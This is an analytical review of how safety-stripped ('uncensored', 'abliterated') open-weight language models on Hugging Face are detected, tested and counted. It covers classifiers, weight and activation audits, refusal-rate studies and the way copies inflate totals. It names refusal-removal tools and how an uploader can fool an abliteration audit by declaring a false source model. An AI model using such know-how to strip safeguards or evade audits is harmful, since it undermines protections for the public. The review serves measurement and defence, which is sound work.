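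### A test on models that already had labels

The test was also easier than finding uncensored models in practice. Most of the uncensored models were in the test because their cards had an "uncensored" tag, and UFinder then received the text of those cards. If that text included the header, where the tags are, the network could have scored well by learning to recognise the tag. The 352 models from the directory were a harder test, but somebody had publicly listed those as uncensored too.

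The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to safety. All the safety-trained examples came from official organisations, whereas many of the uncensored ones presumably came from hobbyists. A network could separate them fairly well just by learning what a company's card looks like. The difficult cases on the hub are ordinary fine-tunes by hobbyists who neither removed refusals nor wrote about safety, and the labelled examples have no group for these.

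Compressed copies of models may have raised the score further. They make up about three quarters of the models UFinder labelled uncensored, and their cards often repeat the original's. If Lin and colleagues split the examples at random, UFinder could have trained on a model's card and then been tested on a near-duplicate. They could have prevented this by keeping each model and its copies in the same fifth, but they don't say they did.

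UFinder may still work well, but 98.85 percent can't be used as its accuracy on unlabelled models, which are the reason for wanting something better than keywords. The candidates also provide little evidence about unlabelled models, because most came from keyword searches. UFinder mainly filtered keyword results, much as GPT-5 did for 10a Labs in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Lin and colleagues later ran 84 of the models it accepted, but those tests can't show how many others the search missed.

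They could have used the graph to look for unlabelled models directly. A program could start from a known toxic dataset or stripped model and collect every model whose uploader declares it as a source, then every model made from those, and so on. This would find a fine-tune with an invented name and no keywords, as long as the uploader had declared the source. Comparing the results with those of a keyword search would give at least a partial measure of how many models the keywords miss.

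### Recovering undeclared parents

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that over 60 percent of Hugging Face models don't declare a source. The problem seems smaller among stripped models that have labels, since 10a Labs could trace the origin of all but about 6 percent of its repositories. But an uploader who leaves out the label may well leave out the source too.

One easy way to fill gaps in a model's metadata is to use its configuration file. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained classifiers on the names of the settings in these files and on the repositories' tags. They used the classifiers to fill in missing licences and reuse methods (fine-tuning, compression, merging and so on) for 167,089 models. They could then trace how each model was made from the one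 before it in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795.

The method doesn't need the models' weights, so it could cover the whole hub with little compute. But it takes the parent-child links from Hugging Face and infers only each link's type. Abliteration isn't one of the types, and it probably couldn't be, because it changes the values of the weights but not the model's settings.

A model's weights are better evidence of parentage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reports that the more steps separate two models on a family tree, the further apart their weights tend to be. Its method measures these distances, combines them with evidence about how weights change during training, and calculates the family tree that fits best.

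*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models' weights without downloading every model in full, which would be slow. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. It chooses which positions to read by a fixed rule based on each weight matrix's role, layer and size, so the positions are the same in any two models of the same shape and their numbers can be compared directly. In one test, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

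On 13 models with well-documented parents, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time, and it raised no false alarms on 107 wrong pairings. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that this is a small test. The tool also doesn't recognise a parent if someone has added layers to the model, and a determined uploader can disguise a model's origin.

Scanning a model takes about two minutes. One machine would need nearly two years to scan 500,000 text-generating models, while 23 machines could finish in about a month. The scans would read roughly 100 terabytes, and a university department could manage the work. They would produce a family tree that didn't depend on anyone's honesty, and UFinder's method could then run on it.

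However, knowing a model's parent is not enough to show that the model is stripped, because ordinary fine-tunes have the same parents. The tool also has trouble distinguishing close relatives and reports a tie when a model matches two members of one family about equally well. This is a problem because counting stripped models requires knowing whether a variant came from a safety-trained model or its pretrained-only sibling.

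*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method for inferring a model's ancestry from the probabilities it assigns to given texts, without access to its weights. A fine-tuned model assigns unusually high probabilities to its training examples, and models made from it inherit some of this pattern. The method was tested on 25 family trees. On a public hub, anyone can read the weights, so running every model to get these probabilities isn't worth the effort. The method would be more useful for tracing the model behind a commercial service, provided that the service reveals the probabilities.

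### Finding the removal in the model itself

A researcher can also look for signs of the removal inside the model instead of inferring it from the model's relatives. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that does this without reading any of the model's answers. It runs pairs of similar prompts through the model, one harmful and one harmless, such as questions about building an explosive device and building a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the model's activations are for the two kinds of prompt, in standard deviations. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, and the scanner treats one below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing.

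Five of the models that Messenger scanned belong to the Llama 3.1 8B family:

| Model | How it was made | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta's safety-trained version | 5.67 |
| Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated | abliteration | 3.33 |
| DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-1.2-Uncensored | fine-tuning | 5.45 |
| dolphin-2.9.4-llama3.1-8b | fine-tuning on filtered data | 1.38 |
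| Llama-3.1-8B | pretraining only | 0.69 |

DarkIdol passes easily, even though it complied with nearly all of the 20 harmful requests that Messenger sent it. Its makers evidently changed how the model responds to harmful requests without changing how it represents them. The pretrained-only model fails by the widest margin, so the scanner wrongly flags it, as the broad definition of "uncensored" does. The scanner was right about 10 of the study's 14 models, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 42 to 92 percent.

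Messenger recommends a second check against a trusted copy of the source model, and reports that this check catches an abliterated Gemma 2 model that passes the basic scan. The published numbers don't support that claim very well. A model fails the check if the direction separating the two kinds of prompt has a similarity of less than 0.8 to the original's, or if the separation has changed by more than 20 percent. At the layer the scanner would normally use, the Gemma model's figures are 0.83 and about 15 percent, so it passes by the stated rule.

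Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, gets better results by also examining the weights. Basic abliteration removes one direction from each matrix it edits, so the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one, meaning a single pattern accounts for all of it. Hurtado measures the share of the difference that the largest pattern accounts for. This share is 1 for a pure edit of this kind and usually lower for ordinary training, which changes the weights in many ways at once. Hurtado combines it with a measure of how much of the source model's internal response to harmful prompts remains.

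The two measures make up for each other's weaknesses. Heretic can remove refusals along several directions at once. The activation measure can miss this, but it still shows in the weights. The weights alone can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them, since either may be a simple edit.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless modifications. With the threshold set on the same models, it caught 93 percent of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones. With the threshold set on other model families, a more realistic test, it caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged 11 percent. On the same set, Messenger's basic scan caught 35 percent, and the version with a trusted source model caught 42 percent.

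The audit requires a full download and the right source model. An uploader can defeat it by naming another abliterated model as the source, because the two models then hardly differ. Hurtado tried this with two models, and it worked both times. An honest mistake about the source does less harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained-only version instead of the safety-trained one, the weight measure fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection.

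This makes modelDNA a good match for the audit, because it could find a model's official ancestor without relying on what the uploader reports, and at worst might confuse two sibling models. Neither paper describes combining the two, but this looks like the best option available for auditing a few thousand models.

Such an audit would not produce a count for the whole hub, because stripped models are too rare. Suppose that 4,100 of 500,000 unlabelled models are stripped. An audit that caught 90 percent of them would find about 3,700, but with a false-alarm rate of 11 percent it would also flag about 54,500 ordinary models, so only 6 percent of its hits would be right. The false-alarm rate on ordinary models may be lower, because Hurtado chose harmless models that are hard to tell from stripped ones. But even at 3 percent, the bottom of the study's margin of error, four in five hits would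 be wrong, and someone would have to run the flagged models to learn which ones answer harmful requests.

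## Do models labelled uncensored actually stop refusing?

Most of the clearly labelled models that researchers have tested refuse far fewer requests than ordinary safety-trained models. A minority still refuse often, and some barely work. But the tests are small, and nobody has tested a random sample of the repositories in either keyword count.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and he edited them. He avoided the standard test sets in case people had used them to train the modified models. GPT-5 graded the responses. A response counted as compliant if it at least technically met the request, even if it was vague or incomplete. Refusals, safer alternatives, nonsense and errors counted as non-compliant.

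The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Nonsense and errors made up 3.2 percent of the modified models' responses, so these models refused about 17 percent of the time.

GPT-5's grades are probably reliable. Sokhansanj graded a sample of 300 responses by hand for whether the model had complied, and GPT-5's grades matched his on all but one, or 99.7 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades matched his on 97.3 percent, and those of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 94.3 percent. Using either of those models as the grader would not have changed the result much.

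10a Labs cites a lower figure for the modified models, 74.1 percent, from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The unmodified models averaged 18.8 percent in that version. For the preprint, Sokhansanj used a different grader, a DeepSeek model that later agreed with him on only 89.0 percent of the 300 responses. Errors at that rate could account for the whole difference between 74.1 and 80.0 percent, and the higher figure is the better one.

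For harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75 percent. It rose least for prompts that asked for biased content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who strip models don't make bias a priority, but flaws in some prompts may also contribute. One tells the model to adjust a score after analysing "this CV", but the published prompt includes no CV, so even a model that never refuses might ask for the CV instead of adjusting the score.

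### What the 80 percent can't show

The 80 percent is a share of requests, not of models. All twenty models could be safety-stripped and still average 80 percent, because stripping doesn't always remove every refusal. The figure is therefore not an estimate of precision for the twenty models, let alone for the 8,608 repositories they came from.

Sokhansanj also did not draw the twenty at random, and eighteen of them have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The repositories most likely to be wrong hits, such as those that matched only "roleplay", therefore went untested. Even if he had drawn twenty at random and found that all were stripped, up to 14 percent of the whole count, or about 1,200 repositories, could still have been wrong hits at the 95 percent confidence level.

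The twenty tested models also differ from the 8,608 counted repositories in ways that probably affect the average. At least half of the repositories derive from Llama and about a fifth from Qwen, but ten of the tested models have "Qwen" in their names and only three have "Llama". Sokhansanj found that the Llama derivatives were among the least compliant modified models and that the Qwen ones generally did well, so weighting the results by family would probably lower the 80 percent. The most common size among the repositories is about 8 billion weights, while none of the tested models appears to have fewer than 14 billion. He found no relation between size and compliance, but that may not hold for the smaller models that most people publish.

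Judging by their names, only four of the twenty modified models have their source model among the five unmodified ones. This matters because source models differ a good deal in how often they comply. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, complied with 39 percent of the prompts. The other four unmodified models each complied with 18 percent or less, and averaged about 14 percent. A published variant named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-Uncensored complied more often than its source, but apparently still ranked in the lower half of the modified models.

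A researcher who tested the DeepSeek model without knowing what it was could easily mistake it for a partly stripped one. Some developers train their models to refuse much less than others do, so no fixed compliance rate separates stripped models from intact ones, and a test has to compare each variant with the model it was made from.

### Counting refusals by matching phrases

Lin and colleagues tested more models, but with a cruder measure. They sent 55 harmful prompts to 84 models that UFinder had labelled uncensored and to a smaller safety-trained group, 106 models in all. They treated a response as a refusal if it contained any of 227 phrases that real models use when they refuse. By this measure the uncensored models answered 69.29 percent of the prompts and the safety-trained ones 23.12 percent. (They put the safety-trained group at 22 models, but the percentages in their results only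 work out for 28.)

The paper says it randomly sampled 84 uncensored models and "confirmed that all of them were indeed uncensored". Neither claim is quite right. It sampled 48 models, twelve per production method, then added the models those were made from, which must include the other 36 uncensored ones. A model tends to behave like the one it was made from, so the 84 provide less evidence than 84 independent draws would. Sampling equally from each method also represents the full set of 11,598 models poorly, because about three quarters of those are compressed copies.

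The word "confirmed" is harder to justify, because Lin and colleagues don't say how many prompts a model must answer to count as uncensored. On average, their uncensored models used a refusal phrase in almost a third of responses. The group as a whole still refused much less than the safety-trained group, but that doesn't show that every model in it had its safety training removed, partly because a model that was only pretrained would also answer most of the prompts.

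Phrase matching can also miscount refusals in both directions. A model may avoid every listed refusal phrase and still produce nothing useful. Or it may open with a refusal and then supply everything the user asked for, which CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls "hedged compliance".

Lin and colleagues' own harm scores suggest that the second error was common. They had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24. Suppose that every response without a refusal phrase, 69.29 percent of the total, scored the maximum of 5. The average score *s* of the remaining responses would then be:

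*s* = (4.24 − 0.6929 × 5) ÷ 0.3071 ≈ 2.5

A plain refusal should score 1. Some of the other responses surely scored below 5, so the true value of *s* must be higher. For hateful, insulting and violent content, the same calculation gives an *s* of at least 3.9. Phrase matching therefore counted many harmful answers as refusals, unless Lin and colleagues scored only the responses without refusal phrases, which their description doesn't suggest. If it did, the models' true compliance rate is probably above 69 percent. The low rate for adult content, 40 percent, is doubtful for the same reason, because those responses averaged 3.79 for harm.

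Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares the two kinds of measure more directly. Young sent 972 harmful prompts to eight abliterated models published by other people. He counted refusals with the 33 phrases that Heretic uses, and also with WildGuard, a language model that judges whether a response is a refusal. The refusal rate was 22.9 percent by the phrase list and 6.4 percent by WildGuard. The phrase list alone counted 1,475 responses as refusals, and WildGuard alone counted 192.

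Young attributes the gap largely to disclaimers near the end of long answers. An answer that gives detailed instructions and closes with a legal warning may contain a listed phrase, but WildGuard would classify it as compliance. No human checked these responses, so it's unclear which measure is more accurate. Young cites earlier work in which WildGuard agreed with human readers better than phrase matching did, though nobody has repeated that check on edited models. Either way, the eight models refused far less than the ten originals in the study, which refused 80.2 percent of the prompts according to WildGuard.

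When Abliterlitics compared a keyword classifier with a language-model judge, the classifier understated one variant's compliance by 13.3 percentage points and overstated another's by 8.0. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct phrase-based results by subtracting a constant.

### Twelve variants of one source model

The test that included that comparison is the most informative so far because all its variants were made from the same model. In August 2026, Abliterlitics ran Google's Gemma 4 12B and twelve altered versions of it on the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. GLM-5.2, another language model, classified each response, including the written reasoning, by whether it contained the requested content.

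This community test has not been peer reviewed. The tester chose popular, recent variants and relied on a single judge. The responses are public, though, so others can check the verdicts.

The headline figures include 100 requests, a quarter of the total, for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The unaltered model complied with 56 percent of these. Several variants complied with fewer, one with only 24 percent, because the judge did not count invented lyrics as compliance. A model that can't reproduce a song hasn't refused to, so the third column below leaves these requests out.

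| Model | All 400 requests | Without copyright | Chemical and biological only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, unaltered | 21.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| huihui-ai, "abliterated" | 89.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| TrevorJS, "uncensored" | 85.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| coder3101, "heretic" | 81.0% | 82.3% | 92.9% |
| Ilya626, general adapter | 79.5% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| jwest33, "null-space-abliterated" | 78.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
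| llmfan46, "uncensored-heretic" | 76.3% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| prithivMLmods, "heretic_decensored" | 72.5% | 75.7% | 60.7% |
| wangzhang, "abliterix" | 68.8% | 73.3% | 58.9% |
| OpenYourMind, "abliterated-uncensored" | 67.0% | 78.7% | 71.4% |
| OBLITERATUS, "OBLITERATED" | 60.8% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| heterodoxin, "apostate" | 45.8% | 45.0% | 17.9% |
| Ilya626, cybersecurity adapter | 23.8% | 19.0% | 3.6% |

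Eleven of the twelve models complied at least twice as often as the unaltered model, so they are safety-stripped and their labels are accurate. But they still refuse at very different rates, which are hard to predict from their names. Excluding the copyright requests, the three with "heretic" in their names complied with 75.7 to 91.0 percent of requests, and the three with "abliterated" complied with 78.7 to 97.0 percent.

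An average can also hide what a particular user would care about. The "apostate" variant complied with 76 percent of the cybercrime requests but refused 82 percent of the chemical and biological ones. Someone worried about malware would reasonably count it as stripped, whereas someone worried about chemical weapons might not. (Its maker used an early version of the Apostate tool, and Abliterlitics expects newer versions to do better.)

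### Labelled models that still refuse or don't work

Ilya626 intended the cybersecurity adapter at the bottom of the table to help with hacking but refuse most other harmful requests. It complied with 24 of the 67 cybercrime requests, up from 7. The same repository also contains the general adapter, which removes most refusals, while the cybersecurity adapter leaves most of them in place. A keyword search counts the repository only once, under a name that includes "Heretic".

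Ilya626 offers both adapters, which are small add-on files, and full copies of the model with the adapters merged in. Someone who downloads a full copy may get hardly any change. The full copies use a number format with limited precision, and most of the changes are about ten times smaller than the smallest step it can store, so the merge rounded most weights back to their original values. Abliterlitics concluded from the weights that the merged copies must behave almost like Google's original, and ran the adapters separately for the test. The 79.5 percent should not be applied to the merged copies, although nobody sent them the harmful requests to check.

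Abliteration can also fail. When Young used Heretic to edit several models, one method left Gemma-4-31B refusing more of the test prompts than before. An uploader who didn't test the result could have published it as "abliterated" in good faith.

Even a successful edit can vary from one run to the next. Young repeated ten edits of two smaller models with a different random seed, the number that determines which settings Heretic tries. The refusal rate changed by more than 9 percentage points in half the cases, and by as much as 25. Two people could therefore run the same program on the same source model and publish noticeably different models under the same label.

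His own variants are not typical of what people publish. Across all five pairs of models he studied, they still refused 31.5 percent of the prompts on average, compared with 6.4 percent for the eight public releases. He allowed only edits that kept the model's predictions close to the original's, while the makers of the public releases had generally accepted larger changes in return for fewer refusals.

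Other labelled models are hard to run. Six of the Gemma variants came with broken configuration files, and one stored its weights under outdated names. None of these would load until Abliterlitics repaired the files. The repairs didn't change the weights, and a different program might have loaded the original files, but an ordinary user could well have given up. A count includes repositories like these whether or not anyone can use them as published.

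A model may also load but fail to finish its answers. Gemma 4 12B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and some edits make it repeat that reasoning until it reaches the length limit. On a set of 1,319 ordinary maths problems, the unaltered model failed to finish 7.6 percent, huihui-ai's variant 24.0 percent and OpenYourMind's 38.2 percent. OpenYourMind says its method is meant for larger models and that this version was a trial.

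The same fault makes huihui-ai's first-place result look better than it is. In the test of harmful requests, 80 of its 400 responses had no final answer, yet the judge marked only 41 as refusals. At least 39 of the responses counted as compliant must therefore have contained the harmful material only in the reasoning, so users who see just the final answer would get nothing from them.

A model that doesn't refuse may still not be much help. In Young's main experiment, a second classifier found harmful content in only 75.1 percent of the edited models' responses that WildGuard had not classified as refusals. Some of the rest may have been evasive or too short, since he cut responses off at 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. He also cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but raised its score on a security task only from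 0.46 to 0.50.

These results may not carry over to the largest open models. The biggest models that Sokhansanj, Young and Abliterlitics tested have about 70 billion parameters, and CTC Sentinel describes abliteration of frontier models as uncertain and often damaging to performance. On a model several times larger than those tested, an "abliterated" label is weaker evidence that the abliteration worked, at least until somebody has compared the model with the original.

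## Do the totals count models or copies?

The published totals count repositories, and most of them are copies. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 67 percent of the models are compressed copies, 28 percent are originals and the rest are merges. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* doesn't separate copies from originals, but at least 4,609 of its 8,608 repositories (53.5 percent) contain files in GGUF, the most common format for compressed copies. The share of copies is probably close to that, though some makers also publish GGUF versions of their own models.

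### Why people make so many copies

Makers usually publish an altered model with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 7.6 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, too much for many home computers to run comfortably. Compression (*quantization*) makes the file smaller but the model slightly less accurate. Users want different compromises between size and accuracy, and some programs need their own file formats, so one model can have a dozen useful versions.

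Hugging Face advises uploaders to consider putting quantized versions in a separate repository and naming the source in the `base_model` field. Following this advice adds at least one entry to the hub without removing any refusals. Some uploaders put every compression level in one repository, while others create a repository for each and so add several entries.

### One source model, thirteen repositories

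huihui-ai's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* is an abliterated copy of a safety-trained model from Alibaba. Featherless (2024), on its page of the same name, dates it to 22 September 2024. Two days later, mradermacher, in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-i1-GGUF*, was uploading compressed versions. Quant Factory's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-GGUF* also offers several compression levels in one repository.

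Triangle104 used a separate repository for each level. *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-Q4_K_M-GGUF* contains one 4.68-gigabyte model file. Three more repositories have the same name but end in *Q4_K_S-GGUF*, *Q5_K_M-GGUF* or *Q6_K-GGUF*. The number after the "Q" is roughly the number of bits per weight. Finally, skilledu re-uploaded the model under its original name, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2*, with huihui-ai's card text unchanged, which brings the total to eight repositories from one edit.

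huihui-ai tagged the original "chat", "abliterated" and "uncensored", and all six compressed copies have the same three tags. Because Hugging Face takes tags mainly from the card's header, a converter who copies the header copies the labels too. The converters added only technical tags, such as "llama-cpp" and "imatrix".

The "uncensored" label on all eight pages therefore depends on the claim of one maker, huihui-ai. If its edit had failed, all eight would be false positives. Anyone who estimates a search's precision from a random sample of pages should treat the copies of one original as a single observation, or the margin of error will be too small.

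The same source model has at least two other stripped versions. huihui-ai's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated* came first, and its card now sends readers to version 2. A459, in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated*, re-uploaded that first version. Triangle104 made at least two compressed copies of a version 3, one at level Q5_K_S and one at Q6_K. Including version 3's own repository, which its copies imply, the count is:

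| Version | Originals | Compressed copies | Plain re-uploads | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none found | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | none found | 3 |
| All | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

There were at least thirteen repositories, three originals and one source model. Six of the repositories belonged to Triangle104 and disappeared with that account, but the number of originals stayed the same.

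### Copies that a classifier could take for originals

The two plain re-uploads don't fit any of the categories that 10a Labs gave GPT-5, because their uploaders neither removed refusals nor converted the files. A classifier that reads "This is an uncensored version" on the card could easily label both as originals.

A re-upload can also have a new name. chvcrp001's *Purpul* uses the card of huihui-ai's abliterated Qwen2.5-72B, including the tags "abliterated" and "uncensored". Its name contains no keyword, so it turns up in a tag search but not in a name search. The card strongly suggests that *Purpul* is an unmodified copy, but only a comparison of the weights could rule out further training.

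Comparing files would work well for plain re-uploads, because an unaltered file has the same digital fingerprint everywhere, but it is nearly useless for compressed copies. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, including those of ordinary models. In 738 cases, more than one publisher offered the same model at the same compression setting, and in 724 of them (98.1 percent) the publishers shared no identical file. Grouping compressed copies therefore depends on names and declared sources.

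Declared sources can mislead too. zetasepic's *Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-GGUF* is both abliterated and compressed, but the hub's family tree lists it as one of 126 quantized versions of Alibaba's model. Someone relying on the tree would think zetasepic had only compressed Alibaba's model.

Merges are harder to classify because they involve some new work. A stored copy of the page for huihui-ai's *Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-abliterated* lists five quantized versions, one fine-tune and seven merges. CombinHorizon gave one such merge a name that starts with "huihui-ai-abliterated". "Abliterated" describes one of the merged models, and the result may refuse more often than that model did.

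Even two true originals can overlap. askalgore made *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) by running Heretic on a model that was already uncensored. The result meets 10a Labs' definition of an original, but the earlier model refused only 10 of 100 test prompts, and Heretic reduced that to 6.

### What the ratio of 2.4 leaves out

10a Labs reports that each original was repackaged an average of 2.4 times, a figure obtained by dividing 8,164 copies by 3,471 originals. This calculation counts every copy as a copy of an original in the dataset. Some must be copies of merges, and others may be copies of originals that the search missed or that their makers had deleted. Adding the 547 merges to the originals lowers the ratio to 2.0.

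The number of copies per original also varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average about 1.9. A typical original probably has fewer, because a few popular models with dozens of copies raise the average. Originals published just before the data collection had also had little time to be copied.

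Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). Copying may be even more concentrated, because RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", and those two accounts together made 40 percent. Removal is much more spread out, and 61 percent of the makers of originals published only one.

Sokhansanj found the same account at the top in September 2025, when mradermacher held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories in his study, or 18.5 percent. Because mradermacher mostly compresses models that other people have stripped, the concentration of repositories and downloads in a few accounts shows that those accounts run large conversion operations. Sokhansanj takes it as a sign that producing reliable uncensored models requires expertise and resources, but that doesn't follow. The concentration is little evidence of how hard it is to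 remove refusals, which hobbyists can now do with one command.

### Who comes first depends on the unit

RichardErkhov's 364 copies outnumber huihui-ai's 192 originals. huihui-ai may also have published some compressed copies, but no more than 127, the number made by the fifth-largest converter in 10a Labs' ranking. RichardErkhov would almost certainly lead a ranking by repositories, though stripped models are a small part of its account, which has over 26,000 models. huihui-ai is far ahead in originals. If each maker is also credited with the copies others made of its models, huihui-ai has about 2,000 repositories, a sixth of the dataset.

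Counting distinct source models would favour makers who modify many different models. MuXodious, for example, used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days. huihui-ai's three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would count only once.

Model families can swap ranks in the same way. At the average rate of 2.4 copies per original, 100 originals become 340 repositories. At huihui-ai's rate, 33 originals reach that number. A family that huihui-ai often works on could therefore have more repositories than a rival with three times as many originals.

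Counting copies of huihui-ai's models probably inflates the figures for Chinese models, which make up 61 percent of its originals. If others copied its Chinese and Western variants equally often, about 1,100 of the roughly 4,700 Chinese-origin repositories in 10a Labs' data are such copies. Leaving out all copies of huihui-ai's models would lower the Chinese share from 38 to about 34 percent. Western models would still lead, by a wider margin.

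Sokhansanj reports that the Qwen family's share of repositories rose from 16.6 percent before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterwards. Part of that increase could come from converters copying each Qwen variant more often. His published totals don't distinguish this copying from an increase in the number of people stripping Qwen models.

### How converters distort trends

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, mradermacher published an average of about 110 copies of stripped models a month, while all makers together published about 130 originals. So one account can affect the monthly total of repositories nearly as much as everyone who removes refusals.

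10a Labs counts a copy in the month it was published, not the month the refusals were removed. Suppose makers strip 100 models a month in March and April. A converter publishes 100 copies in March, then works through a backlog and publishes 400 in April. The monthly total rises from 200 to 500, although makers stripped the same number of models in both months.

Backlogs like this are likely. On the card for *Qwable-v2-GGUF*, mradermacher explains that it may not make "weighted" versions, which a converter compresses using extra data about which weights matter most, and invites users to request them. A request can come long after the original model appeared and can add a second repository for a model mradermacher has already converted. The total can also fall because a converter loses interest. Sokhansanj mentions that TheBloke, once a popular source of compressed models, has become less active.

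Converters who choose models by keyword, as Triangle104 did, distort the totals further. If a hub has 100 labelled originals and 100 unlabelled ones, and a converter makes four copies of each labelled model and none of the others, the hub then has 500 labelled repositories and 100 unlabelled ones. A search that found every labelled repository and no others would catch 83 percent of the repositories but only half of the originals.

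Such a converter can also exaggerate the effect of changes in vocabulary. If makers switched from "uncensored" to a new word that wasn't on the converter's list, the number of copies would fall even if they were stripping as many models as before. The number would recover once the converter added the word.

An account that converts almost every model doesn't favour those labelled as stripped, but each stripped model it converts still adds to the total of stripped repositories. On Hugging Face, featherless-ai-quants lists an abliterated Qwen2.5-72B alongside a Llama 2 model named after Rockwell Automation, an industrial company, and a small Qwen model apparently trained on educational material.

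10a Labs' figures for how selective the large converters are are unreliable. They define selectivity as the share of an account's models that are uncensored, and give RichardErkhov 6 percent. But that account has 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000, which is at most 1.4 percent. Perhaps they divided by only the repositories they had collected from the account. The 80 percent they give for mradermacher could have the same problem, so it isn't good evidence that this account seeks out stripped models.

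### Which unit to use

Originals are the best unit for measuring how much safety removal people are doing. Each one is a separate piece of work, and a converter can't change the number by publishing more files. The number also rises when a maker improves an earlier version, as huihui-ai did twice with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or strips a model again. Distinct source models are a better unit for a developer who wants to know how many of its releases someone has stripped, because all three huihui-ai versions count as one.

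Copies matter for availability. 10a Labs argues that taking down an original doesn't remove the model, since copies remain on other accounts and hubs. Version 2 of the Qwen variant supports this argument. The loss of Triangle104 removed four repositories but only one of the five accounts that hosted it.

For this purpose, separate accounts are a better unit than repositories, because ten copies on one account can all disappear together. The ratio of 2.4 doesn't show how many originals would survive the loss of their maker's account, since popular models with dozens of copies raise the average while others may have none. The share of originals with at least one copy on somebody else's account would be more useful, and 10a Labs could calculate it by matching each copy to its original.

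## What do the counts since 2023 show?

Published totals for these models range from "more than 5,000" to "more than 15,000", and some later counts are smaller than earlier ones. The totals differ mostly because people searched and counted different things. The number of models also grew, although copying inflated the figures up to 2025 and better labelling has probably inflated them since.

### Eight totals

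People also quote several looser figures besides those in the three studies. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing the risks of such models, Casper (2025) said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would bring up some 7,000 models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026 carried by WXXI News, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

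The NPR story also cites the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a US government-supported research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. NCITE (2026) gave a lower total of more than 5,000 in September, after demonstrating abliterated models to members of Congress.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had over 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. The article came out in November, but its count is older than NCITE's. The largest total comes from an online catalogue of abliterated models, updated hourly, which lists over 15,000 from more than 3,600 authors.

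| Date of count | Source | Terms | Where they searched | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Lin and colleagues | 15 terms and 41 model names, then a classifier | hub search, two lists of models | text models, including copies and pretrained-only models | 11,598 |
| 9 September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 18 terms | names, tags and cards, as described | text models, including copies | 8,608 |
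| November 2025 | Casper | "uncensored", "abliterated" | the site's search bar | search results, apparently of any model type | about 7,000 |
| early March 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | 55 terms and 15 account crawls, then a classifier | not stated | models published since January 2024, including copies | 12,182 (3,471 originals) |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | "abliterated" | not stated | models listed | over 6,000 |
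| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | "abliterated", "uncensored", "heretic" | tags, by his wording | models hosted | over 6,500 |
| September 2026 | NCITE | "abliterated" | not stated | models in existence | over 5,000 |
| undated | online catalogue | not stated | not stated | every version, including copies and some fine-tunes | over 15,000 |

Lin and colleagues found 2,990 more models than Sokhansanj, although they stopped collecting ten weeks earlier. Their definition of "uncensored" was broader and included many models that were not safety-stripped. Leaving out the models that qualify only through explicit role-play would reduce their total to between about 8,150 and 11,070. The difference between the two studies therefore does not show that models disappeared over the summer.

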